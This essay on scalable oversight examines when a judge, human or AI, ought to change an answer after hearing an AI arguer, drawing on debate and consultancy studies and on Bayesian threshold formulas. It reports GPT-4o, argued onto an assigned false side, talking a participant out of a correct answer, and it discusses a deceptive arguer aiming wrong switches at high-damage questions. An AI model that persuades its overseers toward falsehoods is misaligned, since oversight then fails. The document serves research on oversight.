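# Confidence thresholds for changing a judge's answer, and the corrections they block

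## What a switching rule is and why a judge might need one

A switching rule sets out when a judge, who may be a person or an AI model, should change an answer they have already given. In AI oversight, the one arguing for the change is usually a more capable AI system, which can persuade the judge to abandon a correct answer or to correct a wrong one. A rule strict enough to prevent many bad changes will usually prevent some good ones too.

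*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) includes two sessions that show the difficulty. In one, a participant read the claim that researchers had shown that air conditioning carries droplets containing the coronavirus. The participant correctly marked it true, with a confidence of 75 out of 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then argued for three rounds that the claim was false, the side the experimenters had assigned it. The participant reasonably objected, asking whether air conditioners recirculate air that may contain the virus. GPT-4o conceded that they do, but replied that poor ventilation was the real worry. The participant's final answer was "false", with a confidence of 100.

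In the other session, the false claim was that observational studies suggest eye protection had no impact on the spread of COVID-19. The participant first marked it true, with a confidence of only 20. Here GPT-4o argued the correct side, and it cited a review in *The Lancet* in which eye protection cut the risk of infection from 16% to 5.5%. After asking some questions about method, the participant changed the answer to "false", with a confidence of 90.

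A judge who accepted both changes, or refused both, would get only one of the two claims right. To get both right, the judge needs a way to tell the sessions apart, but they look fairly similar to the judge. In each, a fluent AI system provides a list of citations, and the judge grows more convinced over three rounds.

### Judges who know less than the system they supervise

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of their output, and those judgments lose their value once people can no longer tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight is the search for procedures that let a weaker judge accurately supervise a stronger AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe the judge usually assumed as weak but "aligned", meaning that we trust its intentions even though it knows too little. Many experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge because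 people are slow and expensive to test.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, who assign the wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses consultancy to imitate a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the judge cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It also studies an "open" version, where the consultant defends the answer it would have given itself. Both COVID-19 sessions were consultancies with assigned answers.

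To tell whether either protocol helps, researchers need to know how accurate the judge is alone. Kenton and colleagues measured this in a separate condition with no AI assistance. Rahman and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the argument, which shows both how much accuracy changed and which answers changed. Accuracy can fall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 as judge fell from 84.38% to 76.56% correct after consultancy with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

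### Four outcomes

Setting the judge's prior answer, the one given before any argument, beside the final answer yields four outcomes.

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior answer correct** | Correct kept | Wrong switch |
| **Prior answer wrong** | Correction | Error kept |

On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. With more than two options, a judge can also replace one wrong answer with another, which still counts as keeping an error.

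*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grid for AI systems that revise a draft answer after retrieving documents, and explains why overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose two ways of revising both raise accuracy by 3 percentage points. The first repairs 3% of the drafts and damages none, so the right policy is to revise everything. The second repairs 13% and damages 10%, so a rule that could spot the damaging revisions would help a good deal.

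A legitimate correction is the judge's own change from a wrong answer to the right one, even if a poor argument prompted it. A lost correction is one that the judge would have made if the rule had not blocked it. Lost corrections are easy to overlook because they look the same as errors that no argument would have changed. Counting them requires comparing the judge's answers with and without the rule.

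Pressing a judge to hold firm tends to reduce how many wrong answers it corrects, even when nobody states a threshold. *Confidence v.s. Critique*, a 2024 study of models reviewing their own answers, found that a prompt stressing confidence led the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct to keep more correct answers but repair fewer wrong ones. A prompt asking it to look for errors had the opposite effect. Losing one correction lowers accuracy by exactly as much as preventing one wrong switch raises it, but a judge who is usually right has far more correct answers to lose. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) shows that a judge with 90% prior accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one for switching to improve accuracy.

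### Kinds of rule

Switching rules differ in their input and in their default, which is what the judge does when the condition for switching isn't met. The last column below shows the result of applying each rule to the two COVID-19 sessions, at levels chosen for illustration.

| Rule | Input | Default | In the two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | None | Keep the prior answer | Blocks the wrong switch and the correction |
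| Always follow the challenger | The challenger's answer | Take the challenger's answer | Allows the wrong switch and the correction |
| Switch only if prior confidence was below a level | Confidence before the argument | Keep the prior answer | At 50: blocks the wrong switch (75), allows the correction (20) |
| Switch only if confidence in the new answer is above a level | Confidence after the argument | Keep the prior answer | At 95: allows the wrong switch (100), blocks the correction (90) |
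| Switch only if the new answer leads by a margin | Support for the new answer minus support for the old | Keep the prior answer | At 50 points: blocks the wrong switch (lead of 25), allows the correction (lead of 70) |
| Switch only on evidence of a stated kind | The content of the argument or source | Keep the prior answer | Depends on who reads the evidence, and how well |

The two sessions show that two reasonable-sounding thresholds can treat the same pair of changes in opposite ways. They cannot establish which rule is better in general, and anyone can find thresholds that work or fail once the truth is known.

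**Never switching and always following.** A judge who never switches keeps their prior accuracy, and one who always follows the arguer gets the arguer's accuracy. AI judges sometimes do the latter, though nobody would choose it as an oversight policy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had Claude Opus 4.5 assess solutions to logic puzzles by the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In open consultancy the judge agreed every time, so its accuracy was 60.8%, the share of solutions that were correct. Following is sometimes the better choice. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 about hard questions got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by deferring to it.

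People may adopt a confidence-based switching rule unprompted. Reanalysing an earlier experiment on factual multiple-choice questions, Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a program that applies the same idea. One model labels how the parts of an argument relate, and a debate follows only if that model's confidence is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.70 sent 332 of 2,407 cases to debate, which changed 84 labels for the better and 48 for the worse. When every case went to debate, 249 labels changed for the better and 236 for the worse. Going by the difference between the two runs, the threshold prevented 188 changes for the worse but also blocked 165 for the better, a net gain of 23 labels.

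Such a rule is limited because prior confidence concerns only the prior answer. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues note that confidence in the draft indicates which changes are possible but does little to predict which one will occur. An answer held with low confidence may well be wrong, but the argument offered may not correct it. A confident answer may also be wrong. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), an experiment in which two AI models debated questions of cause and effect, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with over 90% confidence. A rule that protected every answer above 90% would have blocked all of these corrections.

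**Confidence in the new answer.** The argument itself can raise this confidence, so a high number afterwards may reflect good evidence or just good advocacy. The models in *CRAwDAD* often became more confident in the opponent's answer than they had been in their own. In the air-conditioning session, confidence went from 75 in the right answer to 100 in the wrong one.

A margin rule requires the new answer to lead the old one by a set amount of confidence. If the judge's confidence in two answers must add up to 100%, a required lead of 50 points is the same as a 75% threshold on the new answer. A margin becomes a separate rule when there are more than two options, or when support for the old answer comes from a separate measurement, such as the confidence the judge gave before the argument. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates a margin for a pool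 of a model's attempts at one problem by adding up the confidence behind each answer and subtracting the runner-up's total from the leader's. The method assumes that a wider margin makes repairs no rarer and damage no more common. One can check this by grouping past changes by margin.

Rules on prior confidence, new confidence or a margin are confidence thresholds, which a program can apply by comparing numbers, without understanding the question. An evidence threshold concerns the content of the case, so someone has to read the material and decide whether it passes. Tang and Lin, whose models answer questions from a supplied excerpt, tell the model: "Revise only if the excerpt supports the change." *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) restricts criticism instead of revision, allowing a model acting as critic to flag an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake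 or logical fallacy.

The air-conditioning session offered grounds for an evidence gate to block the participant's switch. GPT-4o first cited a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou that, by GPT-4o's own account, suggested air conditioning might have helped droplets to spread. That finding supports the claim GPT-4o was arguing against. GPT-4o then argued against air conditioning being a primary route of transmission, which was not the claim. In the written reason for switching, the participant mentioned no evidence, only agreement with the AI and the thought that the spread would otherwise have been worse.

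But the judge applying the gate is normally the one the argument has just swayed, and a judge can still misread evidence that is in view. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues describe a model that correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII, then read a passage confirming this and changed its answer to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentions.

### Calibration and discrimination

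A confidence threshold is only as good as the confidence scores it compares, and those scores can be good in two different ways.

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches its share of correct answers. If a judge gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, the judge is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, the judge is overconfident.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) calls it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the AUROC, which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. If a judge gives two correct answers with confidences of 90 and 60, and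 two wrong ones with confidences of 70 and 50, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

A judge can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination, so a threshold on its confidence can only allow every switch or block every switch. Another judge might also be right 60% of the time but report a confidence of 99 on each correct answer and 95 on each wrong one. This judge is very overconfident, yet a prior-confidence threshold of 97 would protect every correct answer and leave every wrong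 one open to change. Whether any useful threshold exists depends on discrimination. Calibration makes it easier to guess where to set the threshold; without calibration, someone has to find the level from past cases.

Actual AI models fall well short of that second judge. Across the studies that Yona and colleagues review, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. An overall AUROC can also hide large differences between subjects. One model in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* has an overall AUROC of 0.712, but it scores 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. The same threshold would be useful on applied subjects but worthless on natural science. These figures describe confidence in answers that nobody has yet challenged, and they may not hold after a persuasive opponent has spoken.

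### Switching is not abstaining or escalating

Confidence thresholds are more familiar as a way to decide when to give no answer than when to change one. A judge can abstain, which leaves the question open, or escalate, which passes it to another judge. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives AI models both alternatives in clinical cases, so they can decide, ask for more evidence, or defer. In a simpler version, where the models could only decide or abstain, Qwen abstained in 29 of 50 cases with a quarter of the evidence and in 6 of 50 with all of it.

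Carro and colleagues applied a confidence cut-off to people's judgments after debate, dropping those that fell below it. Accuracy rose from 61.3% with no cut-off to 75.0% at a cut-off of 85, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. A switching rule cannot drop judgments this way, because it has to return an answer to every question. Where it blocks a change, it returns the prior answer.

A strict threshold has a different effect on switching than on abstaining. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, abstaining often enough to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Under a switching rule, the prior answer stands when a new one is blocked. On a yes/no question, blocking a switch therefore either preserves a correct answer or leaves an error in place, so the harm done by a strict threshold depends on how good the prior answers were.

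## Counting wrong switches against lost corrections

The effect of switching on accuracy depends on how many of the judge's prior answers were right. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right, so prior accuracy *a* is 0.8. After hearing the arguments, the judge abandons 10% of the correct answers (the wrong-switch rate *h*) and fixes 30% of the wrong ones (the correction rate *b*). With 80 wrong switches and 60 corrections, accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the judge was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one.

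In general, corrections make up a share (1−a)b of all questions and wrong switches a share ah, so:

change in accuracy = (1−a)b − ah

This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about why the judge switches. As Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out, it holds exactly for any set of questions that someone scores in the same way before and after. Switching raises accuracy when (1−a)b is larger than ah, which is the same as:

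b/h > a/(1−a)

The left side is the judge's selectivity and the right side is the break-even ratio, which climbs steeply as prior accuracy approaches 100%.

| Prior accuracy (a) | Break-even ratio a/(1−a) | Highest wrong-switch rate that corrections could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |

The last column assumes that the judge fixes every error. Even then, a judge with 95% prior accuracy who abandons one correct answer in ten can't improve their overall accuracy.

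*Confidence v.s. Critique* had already used the same accounting. It measures self-correction with a Confidence Level, the share of correct answers the model keeps (1−h), and a Critique Score, the share of wrong answers it fixes (b). Accuracy after self-correction is the average of the two, weighted by a and 1−a. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 Turbo kept 88.4% of its correct answers and fixed 49.6% of its errors, and its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the much smaller GLM4-9B-Chat did worse on both measures, keeping 77.1% and fixing 45.5%. But its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.8%, because it started with more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to lose.

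### A worked count

Tang and Lin's results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, show how large the loss can be. The model answered 244 yes/no questions about medical, scientific and legal excerpts. It then got each question again with the opposite answer and a two-sentence argument for it, supposedly from an assistant specialised in the field.

GPT-4o-mini initially got 224 of the 244 right (91.8%). It then abandoned 62 of those correct answers (27.7%) and fixed 14 of its 20 errors (70.0%). The net loss of 48 correct answers lowered its accuracy by 19.7 points to 72.1%. Its selectivity, the ratio of the rate at which it fixed errors to the rate at which it abandoned correct answers, was only about 2.5. With 224 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, it needed a selectivity of more than 11.2 to improve its accuracy.

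After the challenge, 72.3% of the initially correct answers and 70.0% of the initially wrong ones were right, so whether the model was right at first barely predicts whether it was right at the end. The design may explain some of this, since the second request did not show the model its first answer. Still, a judge with these two rates ends up at 70% to 72% accuracy whatever their initial accuracy, which is an improvement for a judge who started below that range and a decline for one who started above it.

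The crossover is at a prior accuracy of b/(b+h), here 71.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same expression for the level at which accuracy settles if a model revises repeatedly at constant rates. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) states the condition in terms of errors, with a repair step worthwhile only if the initial error rate is at least h/(b+h). For GPT-4o-mini, that minimum would be 28.3%, but its actual error rate was 8.2%.

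This count can't be treated as typical. When Tang and Lin gave Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, a contrary answer with no argument, it abandoned 3 of 222 correct answers and fixed 4 of 27 wrong ones. Its selectivity was 11.0, above the break-even ratio of 8.2, though a net gain of one answer could easily be chance.

The other is that the opposing assistant always disagreed with the judge, so it was wrong on 224 of the 244 questions. A more accurate arguer would agree with a good judge most of the time and put fewer correct answers at risk. Suppose the arguer is right with probability *p*, regardless of whether the judge was right, and the judge switches only when opposed, at GPT-4o-mini's rates. The judge would then make 62(1−p) wrong switches and 14p corrections, so switching freely would correct more answers than it spoiled once p passed about 82%. In a consultancy where the assigned answer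 is wrong half the time, the judge would lose 31 correct answers and gain 7.

### Adding a rule

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives two identities for how a switching rule affects the number of correct answers:

gain over never switching = accepted corrections − accepted wrong switches

gain over switching freely = blocked wrong switches − blocked corrections

A lost correction is one that a rule blocks. The table below applies some hypothetical rules to GPT-4o-mini's 62 wrong switches and 14 corrections. The last two columns show numbers of answers.

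| Rule | Wrong switches blocked | Corrections lost | Final accuracy | Against switching freely | Against never switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch freely | 0 | 0 | 72.1% | 0 | −48 |
| Block half of each | 31 | 7 | 82.0% | +24 | −24 |
| Block half the wrong switches and every correction | 31 | 14 | 79.1% | +17 | −31 |
| Block most wrong switches and half the corrections | 56 | 7 | 92.2% | +49 | +1 |
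| Never switch | 62 | 14 | 91.8% | +48 | 0 |
| Block only the wrong switches | 62 | 0 | 97.5% | +62 | +14 |

Almost any rule for blocking changes does better than switching freely, because free switching produces 62 wrong switches and only 14 corrections. Blocking changes by coin toss saves 24 answers on average, even though it doesn't discriminate between the two. A rule that blocks every correction and only half the wrong switches discriminates worse than a coin toss, yet it still saves 17. A rule that blocks all 14 corrections comes out ahead if it also blocks at least 15 wrong switches.

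None of that is good enough to beat never switching. To do so, the rule must accept corrections at more than 62/14, or 4.4, times the rate at which it accepts wrong switches. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, derive the same requirement for a threshold on prior confidence. The share of wrong answers the threshold opens to revision, divided by the share of correct answers it opens, must exceed ah/((1−a)b). The formula assumes that b and h are about the same at every confidence level. If a judge rarely fixes low-confidence errors, the threshold must separate wrong answers from correct ones even better.

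When prior accuracy is low, it is harder for a threshold to improve on switching freely. If GPT-4o-mini had started with only 100 of the 244 right and kept the same rates, it would have made about 28 wrong switches and 101 corrections, so switching freely would have taken it from 100 correct answers to 173. The coin toss would have prevented 14 wrong switches and lost about 50 corrections. To improve on switching freely, a rule would have to block wrong switches at more than 3.6 times the rate at which it blocks corrections. Real judges may not keep the same rates, because questions that produce more initial errors are probably harder, and those errors may be harder to fix.

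In Reitich, two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again after reading the other's worked solution.

| Judge | Prior accuracy | Wrong switches | Corrections | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 114 | 32 | 67.4% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 10 | 263 | 85.2% |

Refusing every change would have saved 82 answers for Llama 3.2. For Mistral, a perfect rule could have saved only 10, and a rule that blocked those 10 wrong switches along with 11 of the 263 corrections would have left one fewer correct answer than having no rule. Besides differing in prior accuracy, Mistral abandoned only 5.8% of its correct answers, compared with 27.2% for Llama 3.2, presumably because the solutions Mistral read were much more often right.

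These cases show why a rule should be compared with whichever does better, "never switch" or "switch freely". Compared only with switching freely, the coin toss looks like a useful safeguard for GPT-4o-mini, although ignoring the argument would have worked better. Compared only with never switching, it looks excellent for Mistral, where it would add more than 120 correct answers, but that gain would come from the other model's solutions, and switching freely would add about twice as many. The same problem arises with rules that researchers have built. In one case from Zhang's study of 29 models, a rule beat the initial answers by 26 points, but revising every answer accounted for all but 0.6 of those points.

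### What flip rates and final accuracy leave out

Many experiments report only how often a judge changes its answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) splits this flip rate by whether the initial answer was correct, because flipping a wrong answer corrects it and flipping a correct one introduces an error. GPT-4o-mini changed 76 of its 244 answers. Only 20 of its initial answers were wrong, so the changes had to lower its accuracy, but from the flip rate alone, the net loss could have been anywhere from 36 to 76 answers. If it had started at 50% accuracy, the same 76 changes could have meant anything from a net gain of 76 correct answers to a net loss of 76.

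The share of changes that were wrong switches should be compared with prior accuracy, because a judge who switches without regard to correctness will have a share equal to its prior accuracy. Across the five models in Tang and Lin's main experiment, the share was 70.1%, while prior accuracy was between 83% and 90%. The models therefore abandoned wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, even though most of their changes were wrong switches.

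Final accuracy doesn't show how many wrong switches and corrections cancelled out, and that number differs widely between models. When an "expert" disagreed without giving reasons, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.3 points of accuracy and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 2.7. Llama-3.1-8B made 255 wrong switches and 210 corrections on 1,989 questions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash made 9 wrong switches and 3 corrections on 226. The questions and prompts differed, so this doesn't rank the models, but the counts matter when choosing a rule. Forbidding all changes would block corrections on 10.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's questions and 1.3% of Gemini's. A perfect rule, which blocked every wrong switch and allowed every correction, would add 12.8 points to Llama-3.1-8B's final accuracy and 4.0 to Gemini's.

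Published accuracies give only a range for each of these counts. Reitich works out the ranges for a well-known result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school maths problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. There were only nine errors to fix, so GPT-4 made between 0 and 9 corrections and between 8 and 17 wrong switches. Never switching would have left it with 8 more correct answers, but the totals don't show how many corrections that would have blocked.

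A full record of which answers changed can still be misleading if some answers were unreadable. Scoring programs usually count an answer as wrong when they can't extract it from the model's text, so a model that only fixes its formatting the second time appears to have corrected an error. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer. For two very large models, apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but the net gain among answers that were readable both times was zero. Unreadable answers should therefore be kept separate in a judge's record before anyone uses it to estimate b and h.

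### When one error is worse than the other

So far a wrong switch and a correction have counted equally. Zhang's more general formula multiplies wrong switches by a factor λ, so a rule's value over never switching becomes accepted corrections minus λ times accepted wrong switches. (It can also subtract the computing cost of producing the second answer.) The break-even condition for switching freely becomes:

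b/h > λ × a/(1−a)

At λ = 2, a judge with 90% prior accuracy needs a selectivity above 18. Only one realistic rule in the table beat never switching. It accepted 7 corrections and 6 wrong switches, which gives a net score of +1 at λ = 1 and −5 at λ = 2. For GPT-4o-mini, switching freely would beat never switching only if λ were below 0.23, meaning that one correction was worth more than four wrong switches.

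A wrong switch and a kept error both end in a wrong answer, so anyone choosing a λ other than 1 needs a reason beyond accuracy. I think the best reason for a high λ in AI oversight is that the arguer has some control over wrong switches. A deceptive AI system can focus on the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage, while the errors a judge keeps were there before the system argued. A low λ makes sense when the prior answers come from a quick first pass and their errors do serious harm, as with a missed diagnosis.

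Often, though, the harm from an error depends on which wrong answer the judge gives, not on whether the judge switched to it. A reviewer who wrongly changes "unsafe" to "safe" may let dangerous software through, while the reverse mistake causes a delay. A single λ would average over the two, so weighting each direction separately would be better. Zhang's comparisons all use λ = 1, so they don't show how much other weights would change the choice of rule in practice.

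### More than two options

With three or more options, a judge can swap one wrong answer for another. The accuracy identity still holds if b counts only changes that end in the correct answer, but b is then no longer the rate at which the judge abandons wrong answers.

Swaps between wrong answers are common. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer hard multiple-choice questions and studied those on which the copies disagreed. Copies reconsidering alone made 452 wrong switches, 727 corrections and 744 swaps between wrong answers. Among copies that kept their answer when reconsidering alone but then adopted another copy's answer, the counts were 295, 349 and 316. Swaps were therefore 39% of the changes in the first case and 33% in the second. Blocking these swaps doesn't affect accuracy, so a count of all blocked changes overstates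 a rule's effect on accuracy.

Extra options also make corrections harder, because a judge that drops a wrong answer must still pick the right one from those remaining. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a four-choice question, a model that drops a wrong answer and guesses among the others will be right 33.3% of the time. A judge with 90% prior accuracy that can detect errors but only guess at replacements would therefore have to abandon wrong answers 27 times as readily as correct ones to make as many corrections as wrong switches, compared with nine times when there are only two options.

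An arguer that has the right option can remove the guesswork by naming it. Hao and colleagues' experiment had 1,811 cases where a copy was wrong and kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 891 of them, none of the other copies had the correct answer. Even naming the right option may not persuade the judge. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. The models fixed 51.5% of their errors when all six peers gave the correct option, but abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six gave the same wrong option. At those rates, peers who always opposed the judge would lower its accuracy if it started above 45%.

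## Where the best threshold lies and how it depends on prior accuracy

We can use the break-even ratio to check whether a judge's past switches raised accuracy. During a case, a judge has to decide how strong an argument must be before switching is more likely to be right than keeping the original answer. We can calculate this threshold with Bayes' theorem, but its value depends on whether it applies to the argument alone or to the judge's confidence after weighing everything.

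### The likelihood-ratio rule

Suppose a judge has answered a yes/no question and an arguer supports the other answer. Before the judge considers the argument, the odds that the prior answer is right are a/(1−a), or 4 to 1 for a judge with 80% prior accuracy. The strength of the argument is its likelihood ratio *L*. This is the probability of meeting such an argument if the new answer is correct, divided by the probability of meeting it if the prior answer is correct. If arguments of a certain kind appear three times as often for true answers as for false ones, L is 3, however convincing they feel. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

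odds that the new answer is right = L × (1−a)/a

If a wrong switch counts λ times as much as a correction, switching pays when these odds exceed λ, which is the same as:

L > λ × a/(1−a)

At equal costs (λ = 1), the right side is the break-even ratio, so a judge with 80% prior accuracy should switch only when L is above 4. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the same rule for an observer who has to tell two kinds of stimulus apart. If one kind is half as common as the other, the observer should report the rarer kind only when the evidence favours it by at least two to one.

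The rule is easiest to apply when the judge knows how reliable a source is. If a source is right with probability r and asserts the opposite answer, L is r/(1−r), so the judge should switch exactly when r is higher than the probability that the prior answer is right. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) builds a test for AI models around this case. A source that is right 75% of the time has an L of 3, which is enough to move a judge who was 70% sure (odds of 2.3) but not one who was 80% sure (odds of 4).

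### Chow's rule for final confidence

Now let q be the judge's probability that the new answer is right, after weighing the argument along with everything else. On a yes/no question, the prior answer then has probability 1−q. Switching pays when q is greater than λ(1−q), or:

q > λ/(1+λ)

This threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 80% at λ = 4 and 90% at λ = 9. The formula has no separate term for prior accuracy because q already includes it. After hearing from the 75% source, the judge who started 70% sure should give the new answer a probability of 56%, and the judge who started 80% sure should give it 43%. With a 50% threshold, only the first judge should switch.

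Engineers call this Chow's rule, after *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents that answer questions from hospital records. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding the answer to an answerable question scores 0. A judge deciding whether to switch has the same payoffs relative to keeping the prior answer, so the same formula applies even though the judge can't withhold an answer.

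Song and colleagues note that the formula works only for calibrated probabilities, so they recalibrate their confidence scores before applying it. If a judge's new answers are right only half the time when the judge reports 80% confidence, the threshold at λ = 1 should be a reported 80%, not 50%. The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere, though, as long as they show which side of the threshold the true probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

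With more than two options, the judge has to compare the new answer with the prior one, because both may be wrong. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 40% to the new answer, 25% to the prior answer and 35% to the remaining options combined. At λ = 1 the judge should switch, even though the new answer is below 50%. At λ = 2 it should keep the prior answer, because 40% is less than twice 25%.

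If a wrong switch does as much harm as a correction does good, a calibrated judge does best by picking the likelier answer. Requiring more than 50% final confidence before such a judge switches would block more corrections than wrong switches. A stricter threshold makes sense only if wrong switches do more harm than corrections do good, or if persuasive arguments leave judges overconfident.

### Counting prior accuracy twice

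The threshold should rise with prior accuracy only if it applies to the strength of the argument alone, scored as if the two answers had started out equally likely. That score is L/(1+L), where L is the likelihood ratio in favor of the new answer. It exceeds the judge's prior accuracy, a, exactly when L exceeds a/(1−a), which is when the new answer becomes more likely than the original. A judge with 60% prior accuracy should therefore change its answer only if the score is above 60%, and a judge with 90% prior accuracy only if it is above 90%. If the threshold applies to final confidence, which already accounts for prior accuracy, both judges should use 50%.

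Requiring a judge who is usually right to be 90% sure before switching counts the prior twice if the 90% refers to final confidence. The new answer starts at odds of 9 to 1 against, and the argument has to bring it to 9 to 1 in favour, which takes an L of 81. That standard would be right only if a wrong switch did nine times as much harm as a correction does good.

The two scales are easy to confuse because "confidence in the new answer" could refer to either. A judge can also count the same information twice. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which discusses legal proof, notes that a base rate can go into the prior odds or into the assessment of the evidence. It should go into only one of them. A judge who marks an argument down because its conclusion seems unlikely has already used some of the prior, and shouldn't then require the argument to meet the full a/(1−a).

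English law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Re B*, a child-protection case reported by the New Law Journal (2008), the House of Lords held that the standard of proof is the simple balance of probabilities, however serious the consequences, which amounts to fixing λ at 1. Inherent probabilities still count, where relevant, in deciding what happened, so an unlikely allegation may need stronger evidence to reach the same 50%.

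Past cases can show what a real judge's reported confidence means. If new answers reported at 60% are right about 60% of the time, the judge has already taken prior accuracy into account, and 50% is the right threshold when a wrong change is as bad as a missed correction. If they are right much less often, the judge has either ignored prior accuracy or given the argument too much weight. In both cases, the threshold on reported confidence should be higher than 50%.

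### An example with normally distributed evidence

To see how many corrections the best rule blocks, suppose the strength of each opposing argument is a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is +0.75 when the prior answer is wrong and −0.75 when it is right. The two distributions overlap, so some bad arguments look strong and some good ones look weak. Using x to identify wrong prior answers gives an AUROC of 0.86.

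The formula in Maniscalco and colleagues puts the best cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves, at:

x = [ln(a/(1−a)) + ln λ] / separation

At λ = 1, this gives 0.27 for a judge with 60% prior accuracy and 1.46 for a judge with 90%. The table shows the results of using each judge's best threshold, swapping the two thresholds, and counting the prior twice.

| Prior accuracy | Switch when L exceeds | Wrong-switch rate | Correction rate | Final accuracy |
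|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 (best) | 15.4% | 68.4% | 78.1% |
| 60% | 9 (swapped) | 1.3% | 23.7% | 68.7% |
| 90% | 9 (best) | 1.3% | 23.7% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 1.5 (swapped) | 15.4% | 68.4% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 81 (prior counted twice) | 0.01% | 1.5% | 90.1% |

A rule can block most corrections without being too strict. For the judge with 90% prior accuracy, the best rule blocks about three quarters of the corrections the judge would make by accepting every argument. Out of 1,000 questions, this judge starts with 100 errors, and under the best rule it fixes 24 and makes 12 wrong switches. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would fix about 45 more errors but cause about 126 more wrong switches.

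Swapping the thresholds lowers each judge's accuracy by 8 or 9 points. The more accurate judge ends up 7 points below where they started and would have done better ignoring every argument. Counting the prior twice does less damage, but it loses nearly all of the small available gain.

When prior accuracy is high, setting the threshold too high is much safer than setting it too low. The judge with 90% prior accuracy can't fall below 90% however strict the rule, and 90% is only 1.2 points short of the best result. The judge with 60% prior accuracy would lose 18 points by never switching. Small errors in the threshold matter little in either direction. At 90% prior accuracy, a threshold of 6 or 15 instead of 9 still gives about 91.0%.

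Raising λ has the same effect on the cut-off as raising the prior odds. At λ = 2, the judge with 60% prior accuracy should switch only when L exceeds 3. The correction rate then falls from 68% to 51%, and the wrong-switch rate from 15% to 7%.

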